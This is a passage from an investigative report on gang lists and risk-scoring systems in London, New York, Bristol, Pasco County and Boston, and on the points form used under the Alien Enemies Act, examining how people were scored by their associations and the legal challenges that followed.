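The force also shared the full, unredacted list with public and private bodies, and officers often sent it unencrypted. Local Government Lawyer reports that recipients could not tell high-risk people from low-risk ones and got too little guidance on what to do with the information. The recipients included councils, housing associations and education authorities, according to the ICO's *Information Commissioner’s investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service’s Gangs Matrix* (2018), a blog post by the Commissioner,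 Elizabeth Denham. She warned that simply being on the list could lead a public body to refuse someone services.

The evidence that the data reached landlords and schools is stronger than the evidence of what they did with it. The civil liberties group Liberty, which later took the force to court, lists risks including eviction, school exclusion and the loss of benefits in its statement *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022). Neither Liberty's statement nor Denham's describes a particular person who lost a home or a school place because of the list. Such cases would be hard to find, since people generally did not know they were on the list and landlords did not need to mention it.

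In one leak, an employee of Newham Council, in east London, emailed the details of about 200 listed people to 44 recipients, attaching both a redacted and an unredacted version. The details later spread on Snapchat, and the Information Commissioner fined the council £145,000, as ITPro's *ICO fines Newham Council £145,000 for gang data gaffe* reported. Having their details on social media could endanger people listed as gang members, whether or not the label was right.

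The Commissioner did not order the force to close the list, and accepted that it had a valid purpose. The notice required the police to:

- mark clearly who was a victim and who was an actual or suspected offender
- explain what makes someone a gang member and what intelligence is needed to show it
- delete the informal lists
- write guidance on using social media as evidence
- share the data securely and only in proportion to the need
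- assess the list's effect on people's privacy

### Removing the low scorers

A separate review by the Mayor's Office, published that December, covered more than 7,000 people who had been on the list at some point. Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018) reports that 38 per cent had a zero-harm score at any given time, which is close to Amnesty's figure. The average stay was more than two years. The Mayor's Office told the police to reconsider everyone with a zero score and remove those who did not meet strict criteria.

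In summer 2019 the force finished checking everyone in the green band, the lowest of the three, and removed 488 people with no current information linking them to a gang. MOPAC's *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2021) adds that officers found new evidence of gang membership for a large number of the others. That is a reason to keep them on the list, but it also suggests that their files previously lacked enough evidence to justify listing them.

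The Commissioner declared in February 2020 that the force had complied with the notice. News reports at the time gave a different number of removals. Local Government Lawyer's *ICO says Metropolitan Police have complied with Gangs Matrix enforcement notice* reported 374 since the previous autumn. The two counts probably cover different periods. Both are small compared with the ordinary turnover, since the force removed 2,416 people and added 1,096 between June 2018 and December 2021.

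The list shrank steadily, but the proportion of low scorers on it hardly moved:

| Date | People on the list | In the green band |
|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | 3,783 | 63.8% |
| September 2018 | 3,230 | 64.7% |
| October 2019 | 2,746 | 65.3% |
| October 2020 | 2,399 | 65.9% |
| October 2021 | 2,012 | 65.4% |

A low score does not prove that someone was wrongly listed. In October 2021, 37 per cent of the people on the list were in custody, and more than two-thirds of those were in the green band. Some of them may have been violent gang members who had little opportunity for violence in prison. But 64 per cent of the people who were not in custody were also green.

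### The force's defence

The police maintained throughout that the list "saved lives", as BBC News' *Met Police remove 374 names from gangs matrix* reported. Their main evidence came from the Mayor's review. Among people who had been on the list, convictions, cautions and warnings rose before they were added, fell sharply while they were on it, and kept falling, but more slowly, after they came off. They also became victims less often. The force inferred that the list was "key in reducing risk", and the Mayor's Office agreed that it had a positive effect.

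The pattern is real, but it would probably look much the same if the list had done nothing. Officers tend to add people when their offending is at its worst, and an unusually bad period is usually followed by a better one. Listed people also get older, and many go to prison, where they have less chance of offending or being stabbed on the street. The claimant in Liberty's case, the musician Awate Suleiman, said the Mayor's Office claimed to have allowed for people growing up. Even so, a before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without the list. That requires comparing listed people with similar people who were never listed, as Saunders and colleagues attempted in Chicago.

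It is also unclear which part of the list helped, if any did. Any benefit could have come from close attention to the few people in the red band, about 5 per cent of the total, rather than from keeping a thousand low scorers on file.

### The settlement and the end of the list

Liberty and the Metropolitan Police settled Liberty's legal challenge to the list in November 2022, a week before the court hearing. Liberty says the police conceded that they had operated the list unlawfully and had breached the right to a private and family life. The Metropolitan Police's announcement, *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022), mentions neither concession. It attributes the changes to the continuing over-representation of Black people on the list and the public's lack of confidence in it.

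The police removed more than 1,100 people, or 65 per cent of the list, which would have left roughly 600. Those removed were in effect the whole green band, which the Mayor's review had asked the force to reappraise four years earlier.

Liberty also says that officers added people "simply because of who their friends are, where they live", or because they had been victims of crime. The notice supports the claim about victims. No judge ruled on the other claims, because the case never reached a hearing.

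Under the settlement, people could ask whether they had been on the list, and the police could refuse to tell them only for limited reasons. Suleiman had spent more than 30 months trying to find out. Police had repeatedly arrested him for things he had not done, which made him fear he was on the list, and he says the anxiety at times kept him from leaving the house. The force told him he was not on the list only after he began legal proceedings.

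The force stopped using the list on 13 February 2024. It kept the data for another year solely to answer requests from people who wanted to see their records, and planned to destroy it all on 13 February 2025. Destroying the data protects people from further use of the label, but it also prevents anyone from counting how many victims were on the list.

The police announced a Violence Harm Assessment to replace it, intended to identify "the most harmful and violent individuals who are involved in violence". That description does not mention gangs, which suggests a move from association towards a person's own conduct. The scoring rules will determine whether that happens in practice, and the announcement does not explain how they apply to co-suspects or victims.

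### New York's Criminal Group Database

New York's police still keep their gang list, the Criminal Group Database. It listed 8,563 people in October 2025, about 0.1 per cent of the city's population, according to *Gang Databases Are Crucial to Shooting Reduction Efforts* (Braga, 2026), an essay in the journal Vital City. An older estimate was more than 40,000, though the two figures may not count the same thing.

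The main dispute is over what counts as evidence that someone belongs to a gang. A lawsuit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, alleges that police have listed people for things as innocuous as "liking a post on social media", and that listed people face constant surveillance, invasive questioning, and stops for littering or jaywalking. The case was still pending, with no ruling on the allegations, when The Marshall Project's *Why New York’s ‘Precision Policing’ Raises Civil Rights Concerns* appeared in June 2026.

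Public defenders told The Trace, a news site that covers gun violence, that being in the database could also affect school discipline, raise a person's bail, lengthen a sentence or prompt deportation proceedings. As in London, people have had trouble finding out whether they were listed, and some had to sue after the police refused their requests for records.

The city's inspector general for the police reported on the database in 2023. Braga, who wants to keep it, says the department responded by tightening its rules for adding and removing people. Council member Althea Stevens and public advocate Jumaane Williams have proposed a bill to abolish the database. At a council hearing in February 2025, they questioned whether it reduces violence.

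About 99 per cent of the people in the database are Black or Hispanic. Braga argues that this does not in itself show bias, because 96 per cent of the city's shooting victims in 2024 and 98 per cent of its shooting suspects were too. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that police have listed the right people, because a random list of young men from the same neighbourhoods could have a similar racial make-up. In London, the Mayor's Office made the same kind of comparison for people under 25. It found that 76 per cent of those on the list were Black, compared with 69 per cent of those charged with personal robbery, the closest match among the offences it examined.

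### Did the database reduce shootings?

Braga's strongest evidence is a study of gang "takedowns", large police operations against gangs in New York's public housing between 2011 and 2019. Shootings in and around the housing fell by about a third in the year after an operation, with no sign that they had moved elsewhere.

This is good evidence for the takedowns, but it is little help in judging the database. To test the database, researchers would need to compare operations that relied on it with similar ones that relied on ordinary detective work, such as witness statements and ballistics. Braga reports no such comparison, and acknowledges that he knows of no academic research, in New York or elsewhere, on whether abolishing a gang database would reduce or increase the burden of policing on young people of colour.

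The police department also points to its record low of 688 shooting incidents in 2025. It gives some of the credit to its use of the database after gang shootings, when it sends officers to prevent retaliation and find the shooter. Phillip Atiba Solomon of the Center for Policing Equity told The Marshall Project that a steep fall often follows a steep rise, whatever the police do.

In another of the department's examples, 12 alleged gang members arrested over a series of shootings in Queens were all already in the database. That suggests good recall in one case, but it doesn't show how many people in the database had nothing to do with a shooting. Braga cites an estimate that 65 per cent or more of the city's shootings involve gang members. For a rough calculation, suppose that all 688 did, that each involved two listed people, and that nobody was involved twice. About 1,380 people in the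 database would then have been involved in a shooting that year, as shooter or victim. The other 7,200 or so, more than eight in ten, would not. Some of them may have committed other crimes, and some shootings involve more than two people, but most people on the list would still go a year without being involved in a shooting.

Braga also argues that officers without a database would fall back on stereotypes and stop more young Black and Hispanic men. He compares removing the database to laws that bar employers from asking about criminal records. In one experiment with fictitious job applicants, white applicants got 7 per cent more callbacks than Black ones before such a law and 43 per cent more afterwards, apparently because employers who could not see a record used race to guess whether an applicant had one.

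The risk is worth taking seriously, but the comparison is imperfect. Those employers lost information about what applicants had done, whereas officers without a gang database would still have arrest records, warrants and open investigations. They would mainly lose a label about whom someone associates with.

Braga also cites research showing that structured rules usually classify people better than unaided judgement, and concludes that a formal database with clear criteria may be fairer than leaving the decision to each officer. That depends on officers following the rules. London's written threshold required more than one source, but some officers still presumed that repeat victims were gang members.

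### The list of "gun recidivists"

In 2022 The Trace and the local news outlet Gothamist reported that New York's police had quietly created another list, the Gun Recidivist Investigation Program (GRIP) list, soon after Eric Adams became mayor that January. Ordinary officers could look it up on an internal website, and several units were using it on patrol and in investigations. People could be put on the list without a conviction or even an arrest.

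Accounts differ on who qualifies for the list. The department's chief of crime control strategies told the city council that it covered people involved in multiple shootings over the past two years, and that a listed person "must actually pull the trigger" in one of them. The chief said it included less than 0.009 per cent of the city's population, which would be fewer than about 770 people. But anonymous police sources said that "any role" in two or more shootings might be enough, and that victims and witnesses could be included. The department refused to release the criteria.

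The difference matters most to people who have been shot:

| What the police believe about the person | Chief's account | Anonymous sources' account |
|---|---|---|
| Fired in one shooting, was shot in another | Could qualify | Could qualify |
| Was shot in two shootings | Would not qualify | Could qualify |
| Was present at two shootings as a witness | Would not qualify | Could qualify |

By the anonymous sources' account, a person could be put on a list of suspected gunmen for being shot twice. Even the chief's account seems to let police count a shooting in which the person was the victim, as long as they believe that the person fired in another. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a group that campaigns against police surveillance, gave the example of someone who is wrongly suspected by police of a shooting and later gets shot. That person could meet the chief's test without having fired a gun.

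The sources did not believe the department told people they were on the list or gave them a way to challenge it. One police supervisor described the approach as putting people on a list and "waiting for them to commit gun violence". Washington, D.C., announced a plan based on services rather than surveillance for the 200 people whom a study had identified as driving most of the city's violence. The city assigned each of them a team of three, including a member of the mayor's cabinet, to offer them and their families job training and mental health care.

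## What happened when children and families were scored?

Agencies usually score children to protect them, so using links is easier to defend here than on a list of suspected gunmen. If a 13-year-old spends time with a man the police suspect of abuse, a social worker has good reason to check on the child and doesn't need to suspect the child of wrongdoing. This protective purpose is harder to maintain when the police hold the same records. Bristol, in south-west England, and Pasco County, in Florida, both combined police files with school and welfare records, but families in the two places fared very differently.

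### Bristol's exploitation models

In 2015 a small team from Bristol's council and the Avon and Somerset police moved into a police station to pool what public agencies knew about children. Gary Davies, a former police chief superintendent who by then worked for the council, led the team. As Wilding and Burgess report, Davies reasoned that a school might notice a child missing more lessons while the police knew that the same child had just witnessed domestic abuse for the first time. Together, the two facts might prompt social services to act when either one alone might not.

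The team launched its Think Family Database the following year. It holds records on about 475,000 current and former residents, according to The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects*. The team did not ask for residents' consent and relied on laws that let public bodies share data to protect children.

A police data scientist then built machine-learning models that used the database to score children. The first estimated a child's risk of sexual exploitation. The charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on about 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, and the model was used to find other children like them. A second model, introduced in 2019, covered criminal exploitation, in which adults use children to commit crimes such as carrying drugs.

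Going missing, persistent absence from school and mental health concerns all raised a child's risk score for sexual exploitation. Both models also used signs of poverty, such as rent arrears and free school meals, and checked whether a child was connected to anyone thought vulnerable to exploitation or likely to exploit others. A girl's friendship with another girl at risk could therefore count, as well as contact with a suspected abuser.

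These scores were meant to find victims, but victims of criminal exploitation are harder to separate from suspects. A boy who carries drugs for an older dealer is both the dealer's victim and a suspect. Social workers used the scores to decide which children needed support first, the police used them to look for potential abusers, and safeguarding staff in schools could see them through an app.

The police had a separate score for suspected abusers. IICSA's *Child sexual exploitation by organised networks investigation report*, from a public inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales, lists the factors that counted towards this score. They included sexual and violent offences, but also links to gangs and "links to MISPERs" (missing persons). A man who lets runaways sleep at his flat and a runaway's brother both have such links, and the inquiry's description does not show whether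 the score treated them differently.

Officers considered other intelligence before flagging anyone, and they gave a reason for each name on the weekly list of suspects they sent to other agencies. They kept a separate list of victims. Both practices would have helped in London, where landlords and schools could not tell from the gang list who was a victim.

### What went wrong in Bristol

The council's own analysis in September 2020 rated the sexual exploitation model "Very Strong" for both precision and recall. IICSA was more cautious, citing a study of predictive models in four other areas. Those models had missed four out of every five children at risk, and six in ten of the children they flagged were not at risk. Hurfurt (2021), head of research at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, estimated that Bristol's model may have wrongly flagged about 90 children as at risk of sexual harm.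 That could be true even if the council's rating was right, because a fairly accurate model still makes many mistakes when it scores a whole city.

Davies recalls that social workers already knew most of the children with the highest scores. This may help explain the good rating, since children whose problems are already on file are much easier to identify than those nobody has noticed.

By 2023 the staff had lost confidence. That year Social Finance, a non-profit organisation, reviewed the project for Bristol's council and for neighbouring Somerset, which was planning a similar system. It found the database useful to child protection staff and said it could lead to "timelier responses", but called the risk scores the "weakest element" of the project.

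One staff member had complained in an email that people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month were scoring lower for sexual exploitation than people who had committed burglaries. Others said that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results. One said of girls who were being criminally exploited, "They don't come up, we don't talk about them cause they don't fit." Another used to email people and check details for the 30 names the system produced, but had mostly stopped because it took so long.

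The review attributed this to missing data rather than to the links. The police had wanted to score children across the whole force area, which covers five councils. Talks about sharing data with the other councils stalled, so the police rebuilt the models using only their own data. They still had records of offenders and victims, but no longer had the school, housing and health information that the models had relied on. A model built only on crime records might well rank a burglar above a frightened girl who has barely spoken to the police.

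Links may have added to the problem. A girl whose abuser is unknown to the police has no recorded link to him, so a model that relies on links will miss that sign of danger. But nobody established whether this happened in Bristol. Social Finance wanted to test the models itself but could not, because by 2023 neither the source code nor the list of variables could be found. The council judged the models "not fit for operational use" and shut them down in May 2023, according to The Bristol Cable's *Surveillance isn’t safeguarding*. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept any record of why.

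Most of the errors that staff described were failures to identify children at risk, which are serious but are the opposite of marking a bystander as a threat.

### Did the scores do any harm?

Davies, who has since retired, says any effect was minimal because staff never relied on the scores. "They didn't understand it and they didn't value it," he told Wilding and Burgess. He also says the wider project helped workers better understand children's problems, and the Social Finance review partly supports this.

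The staff's complaints partly support Davies. One would not cite the database's results in a meeting because they feared the results were inaccurate, and another felt uncomfortable using the scores to guide their work. But the person who checked 30 names at a time was clearly using the results, at least for a while. The police and schools could see the scores too, and Davies can't speak for everyone who looked at them. Without records, neither he nor his critics can show what happened to a child with a high score. Debbie Watson, a University of Bristol professor whose team has studied the project since 2022, believes that the models seriously affected some young people in the city.

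The Bristol Cable reports that a man punched a 14-year-old boy in the face outside his school in east Bristol. The boy had a seizure and went to hospital. His mother says the police dropped the investigation and referred him to social services, saying he was at risk of exploitation and might be joining a gang. When she asked the council what information it held on him, it wanted him to email his consent from his school account. If her account is right, the police treated a victim as a suspect, but nothing she has received so far shows that a score or a link played a part.

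### The police force's other models

The children's models were a small part of what Avon and Somerset police built. The force has deployed 40 to 50 models since 2013, according to *Data science*, a page on its website. It released more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models used between 2017 and 2024 in response to a records request. Wilding and Burgess passed the scores to Eticas, a firm that audits AI systems.

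Eticas found that most of the models had low precision. One meant to predict burglars stayed below 10 per cent for more than three years, so more than nine in ten of the people it flagged were false positives. The force says it never deployed that model. A spokesperson said the force had years of results for it because an automated audit had kept running on an old file nobody had deleted.

A model with low precision can still be useful. The Chicago shooting model was also wrong about most of the people it flagged, but it did far better than chance. The Avon and Somerset model can't be compared with chance without a base rate for burglary. But an officer who treated everyone it flagged as a burglar would have been wrong nine times out of ten.

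Eticas also criticised the force's check for racial bias, which compared the average scores of white people and people of colour and found "no significant difference". Suppose everyone in one group scores 50, while half of the other group scores 20 and half scores 80. The averages are the same, but if officers act on scores above 70, they will flag nobody in the first group and half of the second. A proper check would compare how often the model wrongly flags people in each group.

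The force says on its website that an ethics group reviews each data science project. A spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had not yet met, because no model had raised a potential ethical issue. Without a meeting, the force seems to have had little basis for that claim.

The most important model today is in the Offender Management App, which the force designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. Figures released in July 2025 show that the model flags about one in three of the people who go on to offend (recall of about 33 per cent), and that one in four of the people it flags do not offend (precision of about 75 per cent). If 1,000 people on the app went on to offend, the model would flag about 333 of them, plus about 111 people who did not offend.

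That is far more precise than Chicago's model, but the task is much easier because many people with a recent offence on file will commit another of some kind, whereas very few will get shot. As in Los Angeles, closer police attention to flagged people could make the model look more accurate than it is.

Avon and Somerset Police say on their website that none of their predictive analytics "assess the likelihood for an individual to commit a crime", and that the risk scores only support an officer's judgement. They may mean that a score of 60 does not represent a 60 per cent chance. But they evaluate the app's model by counting how many of the people it flags go on to offend, which is how one would test a prediction of crime.

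None of the Eticas findings reported so far shows how much these models used links, or whether links caused their errors.

### John Pegram's request

John Pegram leads a group in Bristol that campaigns for police accountability. He first heard of the Offender Management App in 2023 and suspected that he was on it. As a mixed-race teenager in a largely white town, he had been stopped by police dozens of times. He had also been convicted of assault for hitting an officer in the face at an anti-fascist protest in 2017, though the officer accepted that it seemed to be an accident.

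Early in 2024 he asked the police how they were using his data, and they refused to say. Some months later, after he had hired solicitors, they confirmed that he was on the app but would not elaborate. In 2025 they told him that he had a profile but no risk score, because they had not linked him to any offence in the past two years. He still does not know what else the profile contains. In July 2025 his lawyers warned the force that he intended to take it to court. (Liberty, the parent organisation of Liberty Investigates, which published the Wilding and Burgess article, supports his case.)

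Pegram has a conviction of his own, so he is not a bystander in this report's sense. But he needed a firm of solicitors and more than a year to learn that he had no score. A witness or a sister on the same app would presumably have at least as much trouble finding out, and be less likely to think of asking.

### Pasco County's list of schoolchildren

The Pasco Sheriff's Office, which polices a county of about 500,000 people north of Tampa, kept two lists that affected children. In late 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that one list named 420 pupils who, according to the office's internal manual, could "fall into a life of crime". The office compiled it from the rolls of schools with more than 30,000 pupils in total. It matched each name with school grades and attendance, its own files, and a state child-welfare database that police forces could use to investigate abuse and find missing children.

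The method was a points scheme of sorts, in which people had chosen the thresholds. It gave each child a label in 16 categories, from "on track" through "at risk" and "off track" to "critical". Several categories measured what other people had done:

| What the files showed | Label | Whose conduct |
|---|---|---|
| One D grade | At risk | The child's |
| Three absences in a quarter | At risk | The child's, usually |
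| One "delinquent friend" | Off track | A friend's |
| Victim of one personal crime | Off track | An offender's |
| Two custody disputes | At risk | The parents' |
| Abuse, or witnessing violence at home | At risk | An adult's |
| A household member in prison | At risk | A relative's |

A child who had been mugged once and had one friend in trouble would have been "off track" in two categories without having done anything. The childhood trauma category combined seven experiences that were not the child's own actions, such as neglect, sexual abuse and drug use in the household.

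One bad mark was probably not enough to put a child on the list, since far more than 420 of 30,000 pupils must get a D in any year.

The Sheriff's Office said it used the list only to help deputies stationed in schools offer "mentorship" and "resources", such as fishing trips and clothes. It also said the list was meant to find children at risk of self-harm, substance abuse or becoming victims. The manual mentioned none of those aims, but in five places it described efforts to find likely future criminals. It also encouraged school deputies to use their relationships with pupils to look for "the seeds of criminal activity". One deputy's performance review praised him for filing nearly two dozen interview reports on at-risk children.

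The office did not tell parents, so they could not object. Even the head of the school district said he had not known that the sheriff was using pupils' data this way, though he did not find it concerning.

The office defended its method with a 2015 study which found that young people with several childhood traumas were more likely to become serious, violent offenders. The criminologist David Kennedy, whose own research the manual cited, called the association "extremely weak" and said that most children picked out this way would never get into serious trouble. The study's finding and Kennedy's view could both be right because, as with shootings, a child's risk can rise considerably and still be low.

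### Visits to the relatives

The second list was of "prolific offenders" and other targets. Almost 1,000 people were on it at some point in five years, and at least one in ten were under 18, according to *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020). A computer scored people on their arrests, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and on offences they were only suspected of. It raised the score of anyone who appeared in five or more police reports, including as a victim or a witness. A person needed at least two arrests to get a score, so nobody could reach the list just by witnessing crimes. But being robbed several times could move a burglar up the ranking.

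Analysts then hand-picked 100 people from the computer's results and worked with senior officers to choose a "Top 5" they thought were central to criminal networks. At this stage, a person's associations could matter more than the formula. Rio Wojtecki was 15 and had been arrested once, for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend. The Sheriff's Office said it had named him a Top 5 offender because of his "criminal network and associations". It also said he was in a gang, which he and his mother denied. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about four months. They mostly questioned him about his friends, and more than once they acknowledged that he wasn't getting into trouble.

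His family had no score, but they shared his address, and deputies treated them as a way to reach him. One threatened his 19-year-old sister with a citation for missing house numbers unless she let them search for him. His mother later received two tickets and paid $100 in fines. Other families had similar experiences:

- Another teenager's mother got a $2,500 fine for keeping five chickens in the yard.
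- Deputies arrested a father after seeing his son's 17-year-old friend smoking in the house. Prosecutors dropped the charges.
- Deputies questioned a 25-year-old woman at the doughnut shop where she worked because her boyfriend was a target. She had no record apart from traffic offences.

Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, said that targets' associates "might have nothing to do with the offender", but that if analysts had listed them in the system, "we'd harass them too". Rodgers was suing the Sheriff's Office at the time, so he had a motive to describe it harshly, but body-camera footage and dispatch logs support several of the families' accounts. Among the 21 families that McGrory and Bedi interviewed, two parents appreciated the deputies' help with their children, and a third did not mind the visits.

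In the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, the office said its approach had reduced property crime. Property crime did fall, but McGrory and Bedi found a similar fall in the seven largest nearby police jurisdictions, and violent crime rose only in Pasco. This removes the main evidence that the programme worked, though the comparison is too rough to show that it failed.

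### The settlement

Four residents sued the sheriff with the help of the Institute for Justice, a non-profit law firm. Wilson (2024), writing for the firm in *Case Closed*, reports that their lawyers obtained an email in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". In one video, a deputy told a mother that she was getting citations because her son was on the list.

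The case was settled in December 2024, just before the trial. In the settlement, the sheriff accepted that visits to the plaintiffs' homes had gone beyond what the Constitution allows. A deputy may walk up to an innocent person's door and knock, as any visitor may, but these visits had exceeded that permission. The sheriff also accepted that they had interfered with the plaintiffs' liberty and with their right of "intimate association", which protects family relationships. This last concession is the most relevant to guilt by association, because the parents had suffered for living with their own children.

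The Sheriff's Office played down the settlement, telling FOX 13 News (*Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*) that paying $105,000 was "strictly a financial decision", much cheaper than a trial, and that a court had found its written policies constitutional. This is compatible with the office's concessions, which concern what deputies did at particular houses and not the scoring formula. The settlement sets no precedent for other police forces, but the sheriff promised never to bring the programme back, and a federal court can enforce that promise. The programme's replacement had no scoring formula, though deputies could still visit people they had chosen as "focused offenders".

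### A national plan for England and Wales

Bristol's council still scores children, but now only for the risk that they will be out of education, work and training after leaving school. In February 2026 the Ministry of Justice, which had run the homicide prediction project, announced that it would use machine learning to identify at-risk children for early intervention. The Bristol Cable describes the planned technology as "strikingly similar" to Bristol's, but does not report whether the new system will count a child's links to relatives or friends.

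The ministry's homicide researchers left out police data recorded by address, partly for ethical reasons. Leaving out such data will be a harder choice in a tool meant to protect children, because violence at home is a very good reason to check on a child, and the police usually record it by address.

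## What happens when association is scored in immigration and counter-terrorism?

In Pasco County, a label based on somebody else's conduct could lead to visits from deputies and fines for the family. In immigration and counter-terrorism, agencies have used similar reasoning to deport people, to detain them without trial and, according to Israeli intelligence officers, to choose whom to bomb. The people scored usually have less chance to see the evidence, and the public knows less about the systems. Official documents give the scoring rules for Boston's gang list and for the American government's pursuit of a Venezuelan gang. Most of what is known about the American, Chinese and Israeli security systems comes from leaked files or anonymous testimony.

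### How Boston's police added up contacts

Boston's gang list is a points scheme. The police run it from the Boston Regional Intelligence Center, where they share office space with federal agents. The Boston Police Department's *Rule 335* (2017) listed 20 items that could earn a person points, including these:

| What the files showed | Points |
|---|---|
| Contact with a listed person, in an officer's street report | 2 each time |
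| Gang-related photograph | 2 |
| Association with a listed person, in an incident report | 4 each time |
| Information from an investigation or surveillance | 5 |
| Gang tattoo | 8 |
| Admitting to being a member | 8 |
| Being the victim or target of a rival gang | 8 (3 if in custody) |
| Court or investigative documents identifying the person as a member | 9 |

Six points made someone a "gang associate" and ten made them a "gang member". Association included walking or eating with a listed person, and CommonWealth Magazine reported that being seen with a listed person added two points, even if that person was a relative.

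The item for victims has the same flaw as Chicago's merged label. The police form gave eight points both to anyone who had taken part in a gang-related threat or assault and to anyone who had been the target of "rival gang members". The word "rival" implies that the victim has a gang too. Police could list a boy beaten up by a gang as an associate of its rivals on that basis alone, and one recorded chat with a listed cousin would be enough to list him as a member. The New Bedford Light's *New Bedford PD unveils new policy for labeling gang members* shows that another Massachusetts force also scores victims, giving them four points, or two if they are in custody.

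The points for contacts could also spread from person to person. Suppose Ali is in a gang, and officers see Ben with him three times. Ben now has six points and is an associate. If they then see Carl with Ben three times, Carl becomes an associate too, though he may never have met Ali. Boston's rule gave the next person as many points for being seen with Carl as for being seen with Ali, whereas the score-propagation algorithms described earlier reduce suspicion at each step away from a known case.

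### Twenty-one points

Cristian Diaz Ortiz came to the United States from El Salvador at 16 and lived with his uncle in East Boston. In August 2018, federal agents arrested him in an operation against the violent gang MS-13. *Diaz Ortiz v. Garland*, the appeals court's opinion in his case, says he had no earlier arrests and nobody had seen him take part in gang activity (Lipez, 2022). But Boston's gang list recorded him as a "verified" member with 21 points, all from his contacts.

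Diaz Ortiz received two points for each of eight encounters. In several, he was smoking marijuana or sitting around with other teenagers. The report of the first encounter did not identify his companion as a gang member. The remaining five points came from a school police report, which placed him in a group of boys when a student in a full face mask, whom officers took to be in MS-13, walked up to them.

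Diaz Ortiz applied for asylum. He said that MS-13 had beaten and threatened him in El Salvador because he was an evangelical Christian, and that he feared the gang would kill him if he returned. He also testified that a Christian could not belong to MS-13. The immigration judge reasoned that since he was probably a member, he was probably not a practising Christian. A list built from his friendships had helped to discredit his claim to be the gang's victim. His lawyers say the government deported him in July 2019.

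### Why the court found the record unreliable

In January 2022 the federal appeals court in Boston ruled five to two that he should have a new hearing. Lipez, writing for the majority, found no explanation in the record for why a contact was worth two points or why ten points showed membership. The police had also applied the scheme inconsistently. They scored some encounters but not others, and gave five points for one that looked no different from the rest.

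The evidence was also circular. Several reports described his companions as gang members because the same database listed them that way, and their entries may have rested on the same kind of points. No officer testified to knowing that any of them were members. Federal rules allow a shared intelligence database to hold information about someone only if there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in crime. The majority held that associating with people who may be criminals is not enough.

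Judge Lynch, dissenting, argued that the court should have deferred to the immigration judge, who had watched Diaz Ortiz testify. She pointed out that Diaz Ortiz had never denied that his companions were in a gang. Police had found a chain and padlock in his backpack, which he said were for his bike, and she pointed to a news article supporting the claim that MS-13 members used bicycle chains as weapons. She also noted, correctly, that neither the immigration judge nor the appeals board had mentioned the points. But the board quoted the label "VERIFIED and ACTIVE", which Boston's police assigned by counting points.

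The ruling was narrow. The majority did not find that Diaz Ortiz was innocent of gang membership, decide whether the government had violated his constitutional rights, or ban police reports from immigration hearings.

His unusually clean record also makes it easier to tell whether his links put him on the list. WGBH's *Inside The Boston Police Gang Database* (2019) describes another man who learned that he was on it only after immigration officers picked him up in 2017. He too was listed partly for being seen with alleged MS-13 members, but his file also included a feud with a rival gang and an assault charge after a school fight, which makes the role of his links much harder to judge.

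### Boston's list since the ruling

In 2021, the police had already raised the threshold for listing to ten points and barred street reports from being the only evidence against someone. The second change alone might not have helped Diaz Ortiz, because five of his points were for a different category of evidence.

The current version, the Boston Police Department's *Rule 335, Associative Violence Information System* (2025), has stronger protections. Points now make a person eligible only for review. Staff must also find reasonable suspicion that the person took part in a violent group's crimes within the past five years, and a supervisor must approve the entry. The rule provides for quarterly audits, yearly reviews of everyone under 18 and an address for complaints.

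It still gives eight points to the victim of a rival group and two for each contact, so the boy in the earlier example would still reach ten. His protection now depends on whether a reviewer distinguishes being near a crime from taking part in one. The rule doesn't require the police to tell him he is listed, and he is unlikely to use the complaints address if he doesn't know.

The list has shrunk a good deal. The police removed 2,445 people in 2021 and 2022, and 1,567 remained at the start of 2026, according to the Boston Police Department's *BPD Rule 335 Annual Report*. The totals don't include the reasons for removal, so they don't show how many of those removed were bystanders.

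Federal access to the list is still disputed. In November 2026 Boston's police asked the city council to approve a $13 million federal grant that would fund the intelligence centre. *Councilors, community activists grill police, city on surveillance technology* (Miller, 2026) reports that civil rights advocates urged the council to refuse the grant because the Trump administration wanted the money used to coordinate immigration enforcement. The police rule allows sharing only for "valid law enforcement purposes" but does not specify whether immigration enforcement is one.

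### Eight points for deportation

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) includes a form for deciding who is a member. It applies to Venezuelans aged 14 or over who are neither citizens nor permanent residents of the United States. Like Boston's rule, it is a points scheme:

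| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Living with known members | 2 |
| Appearing in group photos with two or more known members | 2 |
| Often being seen closely associating with known leaders and members | 2 |
| Tattoos showing membership or loyalty | 4 |
| Written or electronic messages to or from known members | 6 |
| Taking part in crime with other members | 6 |
| Phone calls with known members about the gang's business | 10 |
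| Conviction under a law against the gang's activity | 10 |

Officers normally classify someone as a member at eight points or more. At six or seven, they may do so after consulting a supervisor and government lawyers.

Among ordinary links, messages score the most, at six points. The form covers messages that discuss business with known members "and/or are communicating with" them, so the subject need not matter, and a text about football can score as many points as smuggling drugs with them.

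As a safeguard against weak evidence, the form requires the officer to consult a supervisor and government lawyers if all the points come from symbols and association, even when the total is eight or more. But messages belong to a separate category, "Documents and Communications". A man who texts his housemate about the rent, not knowing that officers regard the housemate as a gang member, gets six points for the text and two for the shared home. That makes eight, and the extra consultation does not apply. A supervisor would still have to approve the finding, but might have no evidence beyond the same two facts.

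The form doesn't define a "known" member either. If officers can treat one validated person as known when they score the next, scoring under the guide could become circular, as in Boston.

Under the guidance, a person found to be a member had no right to a hearing, an appeal or judicial review. On 15 March 2025, the day Trump invoked the Act, the government flew Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. More than 100 of them had no opportunity to challenge their removal under the Act, according to *Will Trump Administration Officials Be Held Accountable for Defying a Court Order?* (Ansari and Meraji, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents the men.

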